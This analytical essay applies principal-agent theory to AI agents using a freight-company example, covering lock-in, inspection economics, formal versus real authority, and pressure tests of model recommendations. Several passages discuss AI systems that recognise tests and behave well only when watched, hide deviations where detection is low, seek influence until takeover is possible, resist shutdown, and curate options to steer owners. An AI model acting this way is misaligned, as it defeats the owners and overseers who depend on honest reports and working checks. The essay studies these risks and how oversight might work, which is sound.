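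The freight owner could make her mandate equally permanent by storing it where nobody can edit it, but the agent's conduct could still change. The pool programs do one thing, in the same way every time. An AI agent with a fixed instruction still has to decide what the instruction means when, for example, a bridge closes. The table above shows what happens to the owner's influence as such decisions accumulate.

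### Instructions that outlast their author

More capable AI systems might keep the two figures apart for far longer. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a founder's goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

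The first of the argument's three steps is that a goal need not fade. Digital copies can be perfect, and an institution can compare many of them and go with the majority. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of damage, two or more will be damaged only about three times in 10,000, and adding copies reduces this risk exponentially. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems raised by new technology, because they didn't record enough of what they thought. But a founder could leave behind more than a text, such as an AI system that had spent years learning what the founder meant, or even an emulation of the founder's own brain. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of this stored mind and ask it to judge.

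The second step is that the institution would keep acting on those judgments. Founders now have to rely on people, who have ambitions of their own and eventually die. An institution could test AI systems in thousands of simulated crises, return them to an earlier state whenever they had learned too much, and have less-informed copies check the work of better-informed ones. This assumes that someone has learned how to give AI systems the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has yet, but they think it is achievable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods.

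The last step is that nobody would overthrow the institution. This assumes that it has uncontested military and economic power, and that it could keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth and watch anyone who might threaten it.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) had named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case for the importance of this century, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues supply much of the missing detail. They regard the first and last steps as solid and the second as less certain, because an AI system has to keep learning about the world to act in it, and what it learns might change its goals. Their doubt seems well placed because, in terms of the two mandates, the stored mind is meant to turn uncovered events into covered ones, and it can do so only if it interprets them as the founder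 would have.

If it can't, the institution can instead try to face fewer surprises. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could refuse to investigate troubling ideas, or halt technological progress altogether. A world government might manage that, but a freight company can't stop its rivals from inventing things, so even a perfectly faithful AI system would leave the company exposed to changes in the market.

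Suppose the institution works, and the founder dies. If her choice of mandate made the difference, she controlled what came of it, just as an archer who dies while the arrow is in the air has still hit the target. But she is not in control now, because that requires being able to set goals, and she no longer can. The same is true of the grandfather, except that his instructions were cruder and his heirs could ask a court to vary them.

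The case is harder when the founder changes her mind. Suppose she sets up the institution at forty and rejects its goal at sixty, and the institution keeps pursuing it. Her earlier choice still governs the outcome, but she has no more power over it than a stranger has. She may even be worse off than a stranger, because the institution's safeguards treat disagreement with the original values as a sign of drift. If it compared her at sixty with a stored copy of her at forty, it would conclude that she had drifted.

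Ulysses also changed his mind when he heard the Sirens, and nobody thinks this meant he had lost control of his voyage. But he had predicted the change, knew it would pass, and told his crew to untie him afterwards. The founder at sixty, by contrast, may have changed her mind because she learned something. Ulysses' arrangement couldn't have handled that, because if he had seen a reef and shouted a warning, his crew would have had wax in their ears and tightened the ropes.

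The institution can bring its goal about, but its designers built it so that it would never adopt another. Like her, it cannot set new goals, so it fails the same condition for control. Perhaps nobody is in control of such a future, even though one person chose it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this. An institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A founder could include her own later decisions among these and so keep control for life. But she would lose the protection that Ulysses wanted, because the institution would obey her even when her judgment was at its worst. If the freight owner tells her system to follow new instructions unless creditors pressured her into giving them, the system has to judge whether they did.

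## What monitoring and incentives can secure when actions are hidden

An AI system that must judge whether creditors pressured its owner may judge honestly, or it may decide that any instruction it would rather avoid came from creditors. The owner would have trouble telling which it had done. Economists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly in managers. They ask how much a principal can secure by monitoring, rewarding or punishing an agent when she can't see most of what it does. Kolt counts their theory among the robust frameworks for dealing with AI agents, but others dispute how much of it applies to AI.

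### The costs of letting someone else decide

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) starts from the case where principal and agent each look after their own interests, so the agent won't always do what is best for the principal.

The principal often can't correct this because the agent does things she doesn't observe, a problem called *hidden action*. A manager may stop chasing customers who pay late, for example. The principal may also face *hidden information*, when the agent knows something she doesn't, such as that a cheaper warehouse was available. The freight owner faces both. She doesn't see her system negotiate, and even if she read every word of a negotiation, she wouldn't know whether a better lease was on offer. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole have modelled how such a gap in knowledge can shift the real power to decide. The owner was already at a disadvantage when she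 chose the system, because its developer knew more than she did about how it behaves.

Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting costs into three parts. *Monitoring* costs are what the principal spends on watching the agent and on restraining it through budgets, pay schemes and operating rules. The freight owner might pay an accountant to read a sample of contracts. *Bonding* costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it won't harm the principal, or that it will compensate her if it does. The system has no money, so its developer would have to pay these costs, perhaps to build a log that records every action and that the system cannot edit. The *residual loss* is the money value of the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would have been best for the principal.

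Suppose the company would earn $2 million a year with perfect decisions and earns $1.7 million without any checks. An accountant who costs $50,000 and a log that costs $10,000 together cut the loss from $300,000 to $120,000. A second accountant would cost another $50,000 but cut the loss only to $90,000, so the owner doesn't hire one. Her agency costs are then $180,000 a year, two-thirds of which is residual loss that she has good reason to accept. Jensen and Meckling say that a manager's failure to maximise a firm's value is "perfectly consistent with efficiency". Some divergence from what the owner wants therefore does not prove that she has lost control.

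In practice she couldn't calculate this sum. To measure the residual loss, she would need to know what the best decisions were, and she delegated partly because she didn't know. The sum also leaves out anything she hasn't put a price on. If she would pay $100,000 a year to keep the regional routes, the residual loss should also include the loss of those routes.

The same costs can arise at each level below her, since a manager has to watch his own subordinates and an AI system may pass work to other AI agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervising AI agent that divides a task among specialised agents, each of which sees things the supervisor doesn't. These gaps in what the supervisor sees do no harm if the agents' incentives match the supervisor's completely, but otherwise the system as a whole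 does something other than what its principal intended. If each of three levels loses 5% of the value it handles, about 14% is lost in total.

### How much inspection is enough

Suppose the freight system can gain *g* by acting against the owner's wishes, for instance by signing a poor lease that raises the volume figures it is trying to increase. The owner inspects a fraction *p* of the contracts. When she inspects a bad one, she recognises it with probability *q*, and if she does, the system loses *F*.

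For the system to lose *F*, she has to pick that contract and also see what is wrong with it, which happens with probability *p* × *q*. The deviation therefore brings in *g* and costs *pqF* on average. If honest work brings neither, inspection deters the system only if

*pqF* ≥ *g*.

If *g* = 1 and *F* = 10, *pq* has to reach 0.1. An owner who recognises half of the bad contracts she looks at needs to inspect one in five, or 60 of the 300 the system signs in a month. If she recognises one in ten, she has to inspect all 300. If she recognises one in twenty, the system's average loss is only 0.5 even when she inspects everything, which is less than the 1 it gains by deviating. She must then get better at recognising bad contracts, make the loss larger, or reduce what the system gains.

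Delegating to software changes some of these quantities more than others. Reading every contract a human manager signs is expensive. A computer can record everything an AI agent does, and a second AI system can read the whole record, so *p* can be close to 1 at little cost. Recognising a bad lease is no easier than before, and may be harder if the agent argues for it well.

The chance of detection, *q*, also varies with the kind of deviation. An accountant may catch 90% of inflated invoices but only 5% of poor leases. The average could be respectable, but a system looking for a way to deviate would choose the leases, so the condition has to hold for each kind of deviation separately. For a kind the owner has never thought of, *q* may be close to zero.

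False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an agent who can be punished for bad luck has less reason to be honest. A sensible lease can look foolish after freight rates fall, so suppose that inspection condemns an honest contract with probability *r*. An honest agent then loses *prF* on average, and the condition becomes *p*(*q* − *r*)*F* ≥ *g*. With *q* = 0.12 and *r* = 0.04, inspecting every contract is no longer enough to deter dishonesty, although it would be without false alarms.

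If inspection deters the system from deviating, the accountant finds nothing, and after two clean years he looks to the owner like a waste of $50,000. If she dismisses him and the system notices, it again has an incentive to deviate. To maintain deterrence, she has to keep paying for inspections that she expects to find nothing.

### What an AI system has to lose

A human agent who cheats can lose a job, a bonus, a professional licence or their freedom. The freight system has none of these to lose, but its owner could switch it off, replace it, have its developer retrain it, or take away its permissions and computing time. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) argues that replacing wages with computing time would make little difference to economists' models, because the models require only some resource that the agent cares about.

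The threat of deletion only works if the system has something to lose. A system that aims only to finish its current task loses nothing when the owner deletes it afterwards, so *F* is zero. Deletion would be a serious loss to a system pursuing a goal that will take years, because it could no longer pursue that goal. But such a goal also gives the system a reason to hide what it is doing and to stop the owner from shutting it down, so the threat works best on the systems she has most reason to worry about.

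The developer can bear the loss instead, through lost customers or a claim for damages. This gives the developer a reason to build a better system. But the system won't take that loss into account when it handles a lease unobserved, unless the developer has managed to build that concern in.

Unlike a threat, training can change an agent's aims. A threat only penalises acting on them, so it works only as long as the agent expects the penalty. In training, a developer rewards some kinds of behaviour, and a program adjusts the system until it produces more of them. If this succeeds, the system gains nothing it values from a bad lease. In the inspection condition, *g* falls to zero, so a small *q* doesn't matter. The owner could then leave the system alone for the same reason that most people can leave a friend alone with their wallet.

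But someone has to grade the behaviour during training, and graders can reward only what looks good to them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, attributes misbehaviour in the AI systems of that time mainly to poor grading on tasks that are hard to check. It reports that techniques meant to give the systems a better character did not overcome the problem in practice. The grader therefore faces the same difficulty during training that the owner faces later in recognising a bad lease. Missing a deviation can do more damage in training, because rewarding it by mistake makes similar deviations more likely, whereas a clerk who gets away with something once may or may not try it again.

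The owner can also test several finished systems and buy one that does well. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are unsound, meaning that they would deviate on leases, and that a test passes 95% of the sound systems and 30% of the unsound ones. Then 76 sound systems and 6 unsound ones pass, and her risk of buying an unsound one falls from 20% to about 7%. If the unsound systems can recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, they pass as often as the sound ones, so 19 of them pass and her risk is 20% again. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, makes the related point that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for any system that is after influence.

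### Obedient or merely left alone

Suppose the freight owner has trained, tested and inspected her system, and has found nothing wrong in two years. The system may be doing exactly what she wants, or something else where she can't see.

Political scientists ran into the same puzzle when studying the US Congress and the agencies it sets up. In the 1970s many observers thought these agencies had escaped control. Congress seldom held hearings on their work, gave their budgets and appointments little attention, and often knew little about what they did. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested this view against the alternative that Congress was in charge. Their earlier and plainer account, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), points out that the usual evidence fits both views. An agency won't stray if it expects Congress to respond by cutting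 its budget or blocking its favourites for promotion, so the more effective this threat is, the less often Congress has to hold a hearing or carry it out.

Congress may also have been watching agencies without appearing to. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for trouble themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for people to complain. McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that politicians tend to prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and alert them only to problems that voters care about. Fire alarms have to be set up beforehand, however. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce in advance that they are considering a rule, hear from the people it would affect, and respond to the evidence, so an agency can't easily present Congress with something already done.

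The freight owner could copy this. If her AI system had been required to give regional customers 60 days' notice before dropping them, along with a phone number that reached her, she would have heard about the end of the regional routes within days. The number would not help if the AI system also answered the calls. Nobody would call to complain about a contract that hurts only the owner, such as the overpriced ten-year lease, which benefits the landlord.

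Weingast and Moran tested whether Congress controlled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law and was then the standard example of a runaway agency. They checked whether the FTC's cases changed when the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it changed. They measured those preferences by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave to senators' votes. They found that the mix of cases changed with these scores from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee favoured consumer activism, a larger share of cases came under a new law on honest lending terms, and a smaller share under older laws on small business and the labelling of furs and textiles.

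After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held angry hearings about the FTC, which was supposedly out of control. Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC had been faithfully following the old subcommittee's wishes and couldn't drop its many ongoing proceedings when the membership changed.

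This is good evidence that the commission was not simply going its own way, but weaker evidence that Congress was directing it. A public mood in favour of consumer protection could have changed both the senators and the commissioners. The estimates also stop in 1976, just before the largest change, and the commission didn't follow that change at once. The backlog may well explain the delay, but so would independence. Weingast (1984) concedes in *The congressional-bureaucratic system* that he had argued an extreme view, mainly to show that the opposite extreme was untenable, and leaves open that Congress and the agencies shared influence.

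The owner of an AI system can run a better test than this, because she can change her wishes on purpose. She might pick 100 of her 200 regional customers at random and tell the system to give them priority on Fridays, even at some cost to growth. If their service improves and the other customers' does not, her instruction made the difference, because random selection rules out a common cause. The instruction has to go against what the system would have done anyway. Brandt would learn a great deal by telling his system to drop an established customer, but nothing by telling it to keep them, since its developer had already trained it to do that.

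She can also vary the information the system has about inspection, or plant a temptation, such as a fictitious supplier who offers extra volume if the system leaves a fee out of the monthly summary. In a similar test, Phelps and Ranson (2023, *Of Models and Tin-Men*) gave AI models a shopping task in which their principal's aims conflicted with their own tendencies, and varied how much information each side had. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the principal's aims. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour when the distribution of information changed, while GPT-4 held more rigidly to what it learned in training. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment shows how to separate a response to being watched from a fixed disposition.

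If the freight system turns down 300 planted offers in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than about 1% of such offers. That holds only for offers like the ones she planted, and only if the system couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

| Why the record is clean | If she gives an instruction it would not choose | If it believes nobody is checking | If it could gain far more than usual |
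|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to do what she asks | Follows it | No change | No change |
| Inspection deters it | Follows it where she can check | Deviates | Deviates once *g* exceeds *pqF* |
| Its own aims happen to match hers | Ignores it | No change | No change while the aims match |
| It is waiting for a better opportunity | Follows it | No change, in case it is wrong | Deviates |

A few months of experiments could distinguish between the first three explanations. The last is much harder to test, because a system that fits it would behave just like one that wants to do what its owner asks, except when the stakes are very high. The owner can't offer her system a real chance to take the company from her, and she may not be able to fake one convincingly.

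### Whether agency losses stay bounded

Christiano's worry about AI is largely about the last row of the table. A training process might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake or to serve some unintended goal. They would score well in training because that is a good way to be given influence. For a long time they would make money for their owners and look as harmless as possible. They would stop once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but thinks it very plausible that it would by default.

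He also describes a slower failure that needs no such systems. AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. One of his examples is increasing someone's wealth on paper rather than their effective control over resources. The freight owner, with her good monthly summaries and her two unfamiliar ports, may already be an example.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that agents often earn *agency rents* when their principals can't see everything, meaning they get more than the principal would otherwise have had to pay. But he expects these rents, and the other losses from delegation, to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If an owner loses 10% of output to her agent's failings, she keeps 90 out of 100. With an agent ten times as productive, she keeps 900 out of 1,000. She would be worse off with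 the better agent only if it lost or took more than 91% of what it produced.

Hanson adds that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, as smart as an agent can be, yet the losses in these models are typically modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers would do better by choosing stupid ones. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

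Greater intelligence could, however, bring about several of the conditions that Hanson says do make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who can easily coordinate. A smarter agent can find deviations that bring larger gains and are harder to recognise, which raises *g* and lowers *q* in the inspection condition. If the inspector is another copy of the same AI system, the two may coordinate easily. But the owner can also buy smarter inspectors and play competing developers' systems off against one another, so the direction of the net effect isn't obvious.

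Carlier and Davidson reviewed the economic literature and concluded that it settles little in either direction. Its results depend heavily on each model's exact assumptions. Models with an agent more intelligent than its principal are rare, and Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which leaves out the surprises that many people fear from AI. Hanson replied that one can complain about the assumptions of any theory in any field. That is fair in general, but a model that gives the agent a fixed list of actions can't show what happens when a cleverer agent thinks of one that isn't on it.

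Carlier and Davidson also think Hanson and Christiano are partly talking about different things. Rents are what an agent extracts while doing its job. If the agent saves its earnings, buys a gun and later shoots the principal, the shooting doesn't count as a rent. Christiano told them that people might well be richer in absolute terms, much as China's rise makes Americans better off, but still lose because they care about their share of influence over the future.

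The difference can be large even when losses in any one year are small. Suppose AI systems effectively control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, and the AI systems' holdings grow by 20% a year while people's grow by 3%. After 30 years, people have 2.4 times what they started with, but AI systems control about half of all resources. These growth rates are invented, and today's AI systems can't legally own anything. But Hanson's argument that agency losses stay in proportion doesn't rule out this outcome, because it is about how much an agent takes, not what the agent does with it afterward.

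Hanson's argument also depends on courts or something like them. Economists' models nearly always assume that someone will enforce the contract, and Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI risk, objected that this might not be true with advanced AI. Hanson's own example illustrates the problem. Edward V of England became king at twelve, in April 1483, with his uncle Richard as his protector. Richard, an able administrator, had taken the throne by the end of June. Many child rulers have kept their thrones and plenty of adults have lost theirs, so one case is weak evidence of how often cleverer advisers betray weaker rulers. But it shows that the loss can be total when nobody can punish the agent. In the inspection condition, *F* is then zero, so it makes no difference how much the principal sees.

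Carlier and Davidson reply that enforcement remains plausible while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or if powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people would soon notice if they could not hold AI systems to their contracts, and would stop using the systems. But noticing the problem doesn't seem enough to make people stop. The freight owner might notice that she can't hold her system to its contract and keep using it anyway, because it makes money and her competitors all use one.

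## The formal right to decide and the real power to decide

An owner who can't hold her AI system to a contract can still overrule it. The freight owner has an undisputed right to refuse any lease the system proposes. Economists call a recognised right to make a decision *formal authority*, and effective power over the decision *real authority*, whoever holds the right. Shareholders in large companies have long had a lot of formal authority but very little real authority.

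### Owners who do not run their companies

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership and control had separated in large American corporations. They thought investors had given up their position as independent owners and might merely be drawing a wage on their capital.

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, had already sorted the 200 largest corporations by type of control. In some, one person or a small group owned all or most of the shares. In others, a minority owner dominated, or someone kept control through a legal device such as a chain of holding companies. A person who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, can outvote the other shareholders at each stage with only about 13% of the money in the third. Managers controlled the remaining corporations.

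The shareholders of such a corporation could vote the managers out. But suppose someone with a thousandth of the shares spends $10,000 studying a proposal, and her work makes the company $2 million more valuable. Her share of the gain is only $2,000, so she does better to sign whatever the managers send her, and so does every other small shareholder. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, a survey of the historical literature, accepts that the separation of ownership and control varied between companies but still finds it an appropriate reference point for American corporate governance.

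For the freight owner, as for the small shareholder, finding things out for herself often takes more effort than it seems to be worth. But she has no fellow shareholders, so scattered ownership can't explain any loss of control in her case.

### How a better-informed agent comes to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a model around this cost. It follows the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy they don't own. Aghion and Tirole traced this control to knowledge that the officials have and their superiors lack.

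Suppose the freight company needs a warehouse. One of those on the market is best for the owner and would bring her a gain of *B*. The AI system also has a favourite. Its favourite is also the best one for her with probability *a*, called the *congruence* between them, and otherwise brings her nothing. Some of the other warehouses are so bad that she would never pick a warehouse at random. She learns which warehouse is best for her with probability *E*, and the system finds its favourite with probability *e*.

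If the owner knows which warehouse is best, she rents it, whatever the system proposes. If only the system has found its preferred warehouse, she approves its proposal, because that is worth *aB* to her on average, which is better than renting nothing. If neither has found anything, the company rents nothing. Aghion and Tirole call the approval "rubber-stamping", but it is a sensible choice for her. The system has real authority when it has found its preferred warehouse and she hasn't found hers, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

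Learning takes time and effort. Aghion and Tirole assume only that it gets steadily more expensive as the principal gets closer to certainty. A simple cost with this property is *cE*²/2, where a higher *c* means that the market is harder to study. The owner's payoff is then

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB* − *cE*²/2.

A small increase in *E* is worth *B*(1 − *ae*) per unit, because she would have got the best warehouse anyway with probability *ae*. It costs her *cE* per unit. She should keep studying until the two are equal, so her best effort is

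*E* = (*B*/*c*)(1 − *ae*).

She therefore studies less as the system becomes more capable or more congruent with her. In the original model, the agent also chooses how hard to work. An AI system's capability is closer to a fixed quantity, so *e* is fixed here. With *B*/*c* = 1 and *a* = 0.95, the model gives these results:

| System's capability (*e*) | Owner's effort (*E*) | Owner decides | AI system decides | No decision | Owner's payoff |
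|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 52.5% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0.61*B* |
| 0.80 | 0.240 | 24.0% | 60.8% | 15.2% | 0.79*B* |
| 0.99 | 0.060 | 6.0% | 93.1% | 0.9% | 0.94*B* |

The system's share of the decisions rises from 24% to 93%, while the owner keeps the same formal authority, including her right to refuse. Nobody has tricked her. She reviews fewer decisions because reviewing them has become a poor use of her time, and she is much better off. By the time the system's share reaches 93%, the company has arguably passed a decision handoff, the point at which AI systems make the decisions in practice even if humans still approve them.

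She may still control the outcome. She gets the best warehouse about 75% of the time in the top row and 94% in the bottom row, so she reaches her goal more reliably when she decides less. Whether this counts as control depends on whether the system would also pursue a different goal if she chose one, which *a* doesn't measure. Brandt's system would not.

### Overload, haste and cost

An agent can gain real authority without becoming more capable. Suppose the owner has to divide her attention among ten such decisions, and the burden on her depends on her total effort. In the first row of the table, her effort on each decision falls from 0.525 to about 0.05, and the system's share of the decisions doubles to 47%.

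Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, Aghion and Tirole let the principal investigate only after the agent has made a proposal, and each day of delay loses a day's profit. Suppose the owner needs ten days on average to find the best option, is equally likely to find it on any day, and ignores interest. At a congruence of 0.95, she should approve at once any deal that will matter for less than 190 days. At 0.5, the limit is ten days. In either case, she should investigate a ten-year lease and approve at once a load that leaves tomorrow. Her opinion of the system matters most for deals in between, such as a one-season contract.

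The freight system acts without waiting for approval. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation", in which the agent goes ahead and the principal can step in afterwards at a cost. If breaking a lease costs $400,000, a rational owner keeps any lease that is less than $400,000 worse than the best one, even if she knows exactly what is wrong with it.

Managers of human subordinates have a further reason to interfere less. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, which limits how much they can interfere. This reason largely disappears if the agent is software whose capability is fixed. The freight owner can inspect a lease without discouraging anyone, so her only reason not to is the time it takes.

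She may still discourage the people who work alongside the system. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a firm with an AI system aligned with the firm's aims and an employee whose aims differ a little. The employee makes less effort as the AI system improves, and may eventually "fall asleep at the wheel". In one of their examples, the employee always finds the option he prefers when there is no AI system. If his congruence with the firm is 0.95, the firm then gets 0.95*B*. The firm gets only 0.74*B* with an AI system that has the final say and finds the best option half the time. The system has to find the best option about 95% of the time before the firm gains from it.

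Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes want a less reliable AI system than it could have, to keep its employees alert. Their example assumes that the employee is always right when he tries, which is true of few people. Even so, a freight owner who hires someone to check the leases should expect him to check less carefully as the leases improve.

### When the owner misjudges the system

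The analysis so far assumes that the owner knows how congruent the system's aims are with hers. Suppose instead that she believes *a* is 0.95 when it is really 0.5. With *e* at 0.99, she makes an effort of only 0.06 and approves nearly everything. She expects a payoff of 0.94*B* but gets about 0.52*B*. If she had known the true value, she would have raised her effort to about 0.5 and got 0.62*B*. She would have got 0.50*B* by doing all the work herself without the system. She therefore loses most of what the system could have added. If the true *a* were below about 0.475 and she still believed it was 0.95, she would be better off without the system.

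How long the mistake lasts depends on the kind of decision. If the company signs 300 contracts a month and she learns the best option in 6% of them, she can compare the system's proposal with her own conclusion about 18 times. She should expect one disagreement if *a* is 0.95 and nine if it is 0.5, so she would have warning within a month. But if the company makes four large decisions a year, such as which ports to serve, she can make this comparison only about once in four years. She would learn the system's preferences about fuel contracts long before she learned its preferences about ports, and the two may differ. She would also be slow to learn from results, because a second-best lease can look good for years.

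The system may have a reason to leave her uninformed. In the simple case where congruence is 0.95 from both sides, an informed owner picks the system's preferred option 95% of the time. If she is uninformed, the system gets its preferred option whenever it has found one, which is 99% of the time for a very capable system and 50% for a mediocre one. Helping her understand the market therefore benefits the mediocre system but not the very capable one, which loses by it. Aghion and Tirole derive this result for a subordinate deciding whether to share what he knows. It applies to an AI system only if the system pursues its preferred options strategically. The very capable system's loss is small here, but it would be large at a congruence of 0.5.

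### Limits of the model

The model leaves out losses. It assumes that a bad warehouse brings the owner nothing, but a bad ten-year lease could ruin her. If the wrong choice costs her *L*, she should approve a proposal without studying it only if *aB* is greater than (1 − *a*)*L*. At a congruence of 0.95, *L* must be less than 19*B*. For larger losses, she should refuse unless the agent gives her a reason to sign.

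Aghion and Tirole also note in a footnote that an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the options that would lose her money. This works only if she can verify what the agent shows her. The freight owner might refuse every lease until the agent shows her, with figures her bank can confirm, that the company could pay the rent if traffic fell by half. She would still not know which lease was best, but her formal authority would protect her from the worst ones.

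The model also assumes that the cost of learning, *c*, is fixed. If the owner's knowledge of the market fades and *c* doubles, her best effort halves. She then learns even less, which may raise *c* again. MIT describes a model in which this happens to a whole community. Very accurate AI agents make it less worthwhile for individuals to learn, and their learning maintains the general knowledge that everyone uses. The model has a tipping point at a critical level of that knowledge. In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. This result depends on the model's assumptions about learning. Aghion and Tirole's calculation couldn't show such an effect because it covers only a single decision.

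In the model, an informed principal also knows about every option. In practice, the freight owner is more likely to see a list of three warehouses that the system has chosen for her.

### Power over the menu

Suppose there are ten suitable warehouses, and the system favours the one the owner would rank fourth. It shows her only that one and her seventh and ninth choices. She visits all three, reads the contracts in full, and chooses the one the system favours. Nobody lied to her or overruled her, and she understood everything she was shown. The system still secured the outcome it favoured by leaving out the three warehouses she would have ranked higher, and she can't learn about them from studying the list.

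She could reject the whole list, but how much that helps depends on how long she can wait for another. If the present lease has a year to run, she can tell the system to look again. If it ends tomorrow and there are frozen goods on the dock, she will accept almost any refrigerated space. An agent that controls when a proposal arrives therefore partly controls which options she has. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent with a project its principal wouldn't like might want to delay proposing it, to leave less time for checking, though a sensible principal might treat a late proposal as a warning.

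Wording and defaults can also steer her. A lease described as having a 90% chance of making money sounds better than the same lease described as having a 10% chance of losing money. A lease that goes ahead unless she objects by Friday will go ahead more often than one that needs her signature.

Scientists who work with AI face the same problem. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence a researcher sees can shape the decision without having any right to approve it. They regard human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. The owner choosing among three warehouses might pass this test, but to protect herself she would have to request a check on what the system left out.

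One simple precaution is to form a view before seeing the system's answer. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research institute RAND, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The freight owner could write down three warehouses before opening the system's list, then ask about any that are missing. She could also have another developer's system make a list. Neither precaution helps much if she no longer knows the market and both systems tend to leave out the same warehouses.

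### Recommendations that training rules out

An AI system can narrow the options it presents without trying to manipulate anyone. Developers train AI models to be safe, honest and considerate, and this training also affects what the models recommend to a business. *Behavioural feasible set* calls the result "stacked delegation", in which a company delegates judgment to a system whose limits another company has set. The deploying company can change the instructions and the workflow, and its employees can change their questions, but neither can change the training.

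The paper tests how far four AI models would move from their usual recommendations. Two are small commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other two are versions of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one from before and one from after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Comparing the Llama versions shows the effect of this training because they are otherwise the same.

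In each of 20 business scenarios, each model had to choose between a cautious option and one that favoured profit or efficiency. In one scenario, tests at a food company found contamination that was below the legal limit but rising. The company could keep producing and monitor the problem, or stop and look for the source. Each scenario had four versions, one in neutral wording and three that added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. Each model answered every version 50 times, giving 4,000 answers per model. A reversal means that a model chose the cautious option at least half the time under neutral wording, but less than half the time under pressure.

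| Model | Scenarios with a cautious neutral answer | Reversals under pressure | Average share of cautious answers in those scenarios, neutral → pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) | 58% → 43% |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) | 92% → 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) | 100% → 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) | 100% → 98% |

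The training clearly made Llama more cautious, but the reversal rates overstate the evidence that it also made Llama less flexible. Before training, Llama chose the cautious option 58% of the time in the scenarios that counted, so a shift of 15 percentage points was usually enough for a reversal. After training it shifted by 10 points, which isn't much less, but it started from 92%, so a reversal usually needed a much larger shift. GPT-5 mini shifted more than either version of Llama and still reversed only a quarter of the time. The untrained Llama may also have been choosing almost at random, in which case its reversals weren't a sign of useful flexibility.

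The paper's theory explains why the starting point matters so much. It represents each system as having a limited budget for moving away from its neutral recommendations, and measures the distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a system makes the cautious choice with probability *p*, the smallest budget that could bring it to an even split is

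½ ln[1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))].

The budget needed is 0.51 for *p* = 0.9, 1.61 for *p* = 0.99 and 2.76 for *p* = 0.999. A company could therefore use a system's neutral answers to judge in advance how hard it would be to reverse the system's decision. Results from the trained Llama's 19 cautious scenarios are consistent with this, though the numbers are small: at least one kind of pressure produced a reversal in two of the four scenarios that needed the smallest budgets, and in none of the nine that needed the largest.

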